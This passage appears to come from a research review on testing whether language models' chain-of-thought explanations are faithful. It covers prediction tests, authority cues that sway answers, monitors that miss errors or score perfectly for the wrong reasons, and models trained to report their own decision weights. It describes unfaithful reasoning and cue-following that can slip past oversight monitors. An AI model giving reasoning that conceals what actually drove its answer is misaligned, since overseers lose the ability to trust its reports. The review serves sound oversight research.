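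Editing the text could help show whether the sentence about deferring to the professor affected the model's answer. An experimenter could delete that sentence, leave the argument for A, and let the model finish. If the model now answers A, the sentence helped produce the original answer, B. If it still answers B, something else probably led to that answer. Observers would make the same prediction in both cases, so their accuracy is not evidence for either one.

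Training on a prediction test also makes the test weaker evidence of faithfulness, because training favors reasoning that helps the observer predict, whether or not that reasoning is true. The problem is smaller for cue questions, where an explanation cannot easily lead the observer to the right prediction without correctly conveying whether the cue mattered. General questions make it easier for false reasons to lead to correct predictions.

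In one SNLI item, a man with a backpack looks at white objects on the ground, and the model has to decide whether it follows that he is hiking. It answered no, reasoning that he might be on a street. A follow-up question placed him on a mountain trail, and the model still answered no, contrary to what an observer had predicted from its reasoning. After training, the model reasoned that he could be standing, and the observer predicted correctly. Hase and Potts conclude that the new reasoning reflects the model's behaviour more accurately. But a model biased toward answering no would have given the same two answers. A follow-up in which the man is walking up the trail would distinguish this bias from the stated reasoning, because only the biased model should still answer no.

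The training can change a model's behaviour to match its explanations. It gives extra weight to reasoning that corrects an observer's prediction, and observers mostly predict wrongly when a cue has changed the model's answer. The extra weight therefore rewards the model for following cues as well as for disclosing them. Hase and Potts set the extra weight at five, which kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large models, and warn that a higher weight can make models follow cues more often.

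### Evidence from inside the model

Prediction tests could benefit from evidence about the computation itself. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected evidence from prediction tests and evidence about the computation in two studies. They use "monitorability" to mean how well a person or program can detect something about a model from its reasoning and answers.

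In the first study, DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in 200 pieces of code, then reread its own analyses while Li and colleagues recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They could tell quite reliably from the activations whether an analysis identified a flaw. But a simple program that used only the words did about as well, so the activations may have reflected only the text the model was reading.

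They then intervened by finding a pattern in the activations that went with identifying a flaw, holding it at its average level and having the model analyse the code again. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they did the same to random patterns. Statements identifying a flaw disappeared from 13 of the 27 analyses that had contained them. This is causal evidence that bears on faithfulness, because something linked to the stated reasoning also affects the verdict. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the difference in verdicts was borderline (p = 0.051), only 36 of the 59 pairs had verdicts that could be compared, and the intervention may have disturbed more than the step of identifying a flaw.

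A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jurors received the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer. Their judgments matched the human label in 42% of cases, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53%. In one case, they accepted a claim that null characters hidden in a string would make a program reserve too little memory. The claim was wrong because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character.

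The jury's failure is weak evidence about whether the reasoning was faithful. The jury had to decide whether the analysis was right, which is equally hard whether or not the analysis describes how the model reached its answer. Two human experts with the same material agreed moderately well, so the jury may have lacked the skill. Li and colleagues also deliberately filled the test with cases that monitors tend to get wrong, so 42% is not an estimate of the jury's accuracy on ordinary code.

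The second study had the opposite result. It added a cue to factual questions, saying that a Stanford professor of the subject had reviewed the question and favoured a particular wrong option. For example, DeepSeek-14B correctly answered that a speech by Pope Urban II was about pilgrimage, but switched to trade routes when the cue said the professor favoured that answer. It did not switch when the prompt presented trade routes as the user's own view, which suggests that the appeal to authority mattered, not just the mention of an option.

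In all 22 cases, the monitor, GPT-5.4, correctly judged whether the cue had changed the answer. But it had the answer key, and all 11 changed answers were the professor's wrong option, while all 11 unchanged answers were correct. It could have scored 22 out of 22 by checking only whether each answer was correct. The perfect score was therefore just as likely if the reasoning text was false or missing, so it is not evidence of faithfulness.

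Li and colleagues also tried to find where in the network the cue took effect. In seven tests, they copied activations from a run without the cue into a run with it, then measured how far this restored the model's preference for the correct answer. One search found places where copying seemed to help more in changed cases than in unchanged ones, but follow-up tests did not confirm the difference. They stress that this does not rule out such a place or show that the reasoning is unfaithful. The cue's effect may be spread across the network, or their methods may have missed it. Of the reasoning texts, 73% mentioned the professor, but a mention does not establish that the cue acted as described.

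Reading activations without intervening also has limits. *Would this change your answer?* tested three tools for doing this by asking whether a specific edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma seemed to make a coding error because a function's parameters had misleading names. If so, renaming them should prevent the error. Observers with the tools predicted the effects of such edits no better than observers who read only the transcript. The tools' output usually included descriptions of both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one had caused the other.

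Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should state which links in their argument they have tested. A claim about reasoning text can depend on whether the text reflects the model's computation, whether the answer depends on the text, and whether a monitor can use the text and answer to detect what it is meant to find. Each link that a claim needs is labelled supported, unsupported or assumed. The evidence justifies the conclusion only if every link is supported. If any link is unsupported, the evidence does not justify the conclusion, and if some are only assumed, the conclusion is conditional.

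They apply this to a university that uses DeepSeek-14B as a tutor. Their second study supports using the monitor to flag answers that an authority had swayed, at least in similar cases. The university could treat an answer as based on the reasoning only conditionally, because nobody had edited the reasoning to see whether the answer changed. It should not show students the reasoning as an account of how the model got its answer.

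This would prevent many mistaken inferences from predictive gain to faithfulness, but the labels don't show how strong the evidence is. "Unsupported" covers both links that a test contradicted and links that it left unresolved. A "supported" link may rest on an easy test, as the perfect score on 22 cases shows. Researchers could also report how likely the same result would have been if the link had failed. For those 22 cases, that means reporting the score of the rule that looks only at the answer.

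### Models with a known decision rule

Explanations are easier to check if the experimenter chooses the rule that a model learns. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. Each character had a random weight from −100 to 100 for each attribute and chose the option with the higher weighted total. The training data included 50 choices per character but not the weights.

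Suppose a simplified rule gives size a weight of −80 and natural light a weight of 40, with each measured from 0 to 1. A large, bright condo with values of 0.9 and 0.6 scores −72 + 24 = −48. A small, darker one with values of 0.2 and 0.4 scores −16 + 16 = 0, so Macbeth chooses the small one. An observer using common sense would predict the large one, and a model that invented a sensible-sounding reason would probably report a preference for space. Random weights therefore make it possible to distinguish a true report from one that is only plausible.

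After training, the models' choices followed the intended rules closely. Plunkett and colleagues used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it was using, and these correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87 (1 would be a perfect match). In separate conversations, where the models could not look back at their choices, they reported how heavily they weighed each attribute. These reports correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 and 0.50. The same models' reports from before training correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense cannot account for the match.

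Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports also became more accurate for new characters whose preferences had not been trained into the models, with correlations rising from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

This is much stronger evidence of accurate self-description than a gain on ordinary questions, but it does not show that the models introspected. Plunkett and colleagues point out that learning to choose by certain weights may also have given the models a separate tendency to report those weights. The rule is also known only from the models' choices. Those choices fit a weighted sum, but the models might produce them by other steps, just as the two programs that add the numbers from 1 to 100 reach the same total in different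 ways.

In a follow-up study, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) examined the network as well as the reports. They trained open Qwen3 models on the same kind of choices. Partway through training, the 32-billion-parameter model already chose well. The weights it used had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights it used. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The reports had improved much more than the choices, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

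Two smaller models chose well, but their reports tended to run opposite to their choices, and nobody has explained why. An observer who took such a report at face value would predict the model's choices badly. If the observer had noticed the pattern, they could reverse every reported weight and do better than chance, so even a false report would be useful for prediction.

Atkinson and colleagues distinguish whether a report is accurate from whether the process it describes caused it. To study the cause, they built 32 pairs of models. In each pair, both models' choices closely followed the same rule, but only one model reported its weights accurately. They used a version of Integrated Gradients to score how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two sets of scores were more alike in the models that reported accurately, with an average similarity of 0.34 compared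 with 0.08 in the others (1 would mean the same pattern).

They checked this by switching on only the components that mattered most for one task and measuring the effect on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to reproduce the same share of the effect. This suggests that these models used some of the same learned information to choose and to report, a connection that a prediction test cannot establish.

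The similarity scores of the two groups overlapped, so the method cannot reliably classify a single model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but come from a different mechanism than its choices. By the usual definition, such a report is faithful because it correctly describes how the model chooses. But it could become false without warning if further training changed the choices but not the reporting mechanism.

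Experimenters could also use models with known rules to measure likelihoods instead of guessing them. They could show observers some reports that match a model's weights and others that do not, and count how often each kind improves the observers' predictions. If 70 of 100 accurate reports and 20 of 100 inaccurate ones did so, the likelihood ratio would be 3.5. The 32 pairs would be a good place to start, because the models in each pair make similar choices and differ mainly in what they report. The ratio might not hold for chain-of-thought rationales, though, since a list of five weights is far easier to apply to a new case than several paragraphs of legal argument.
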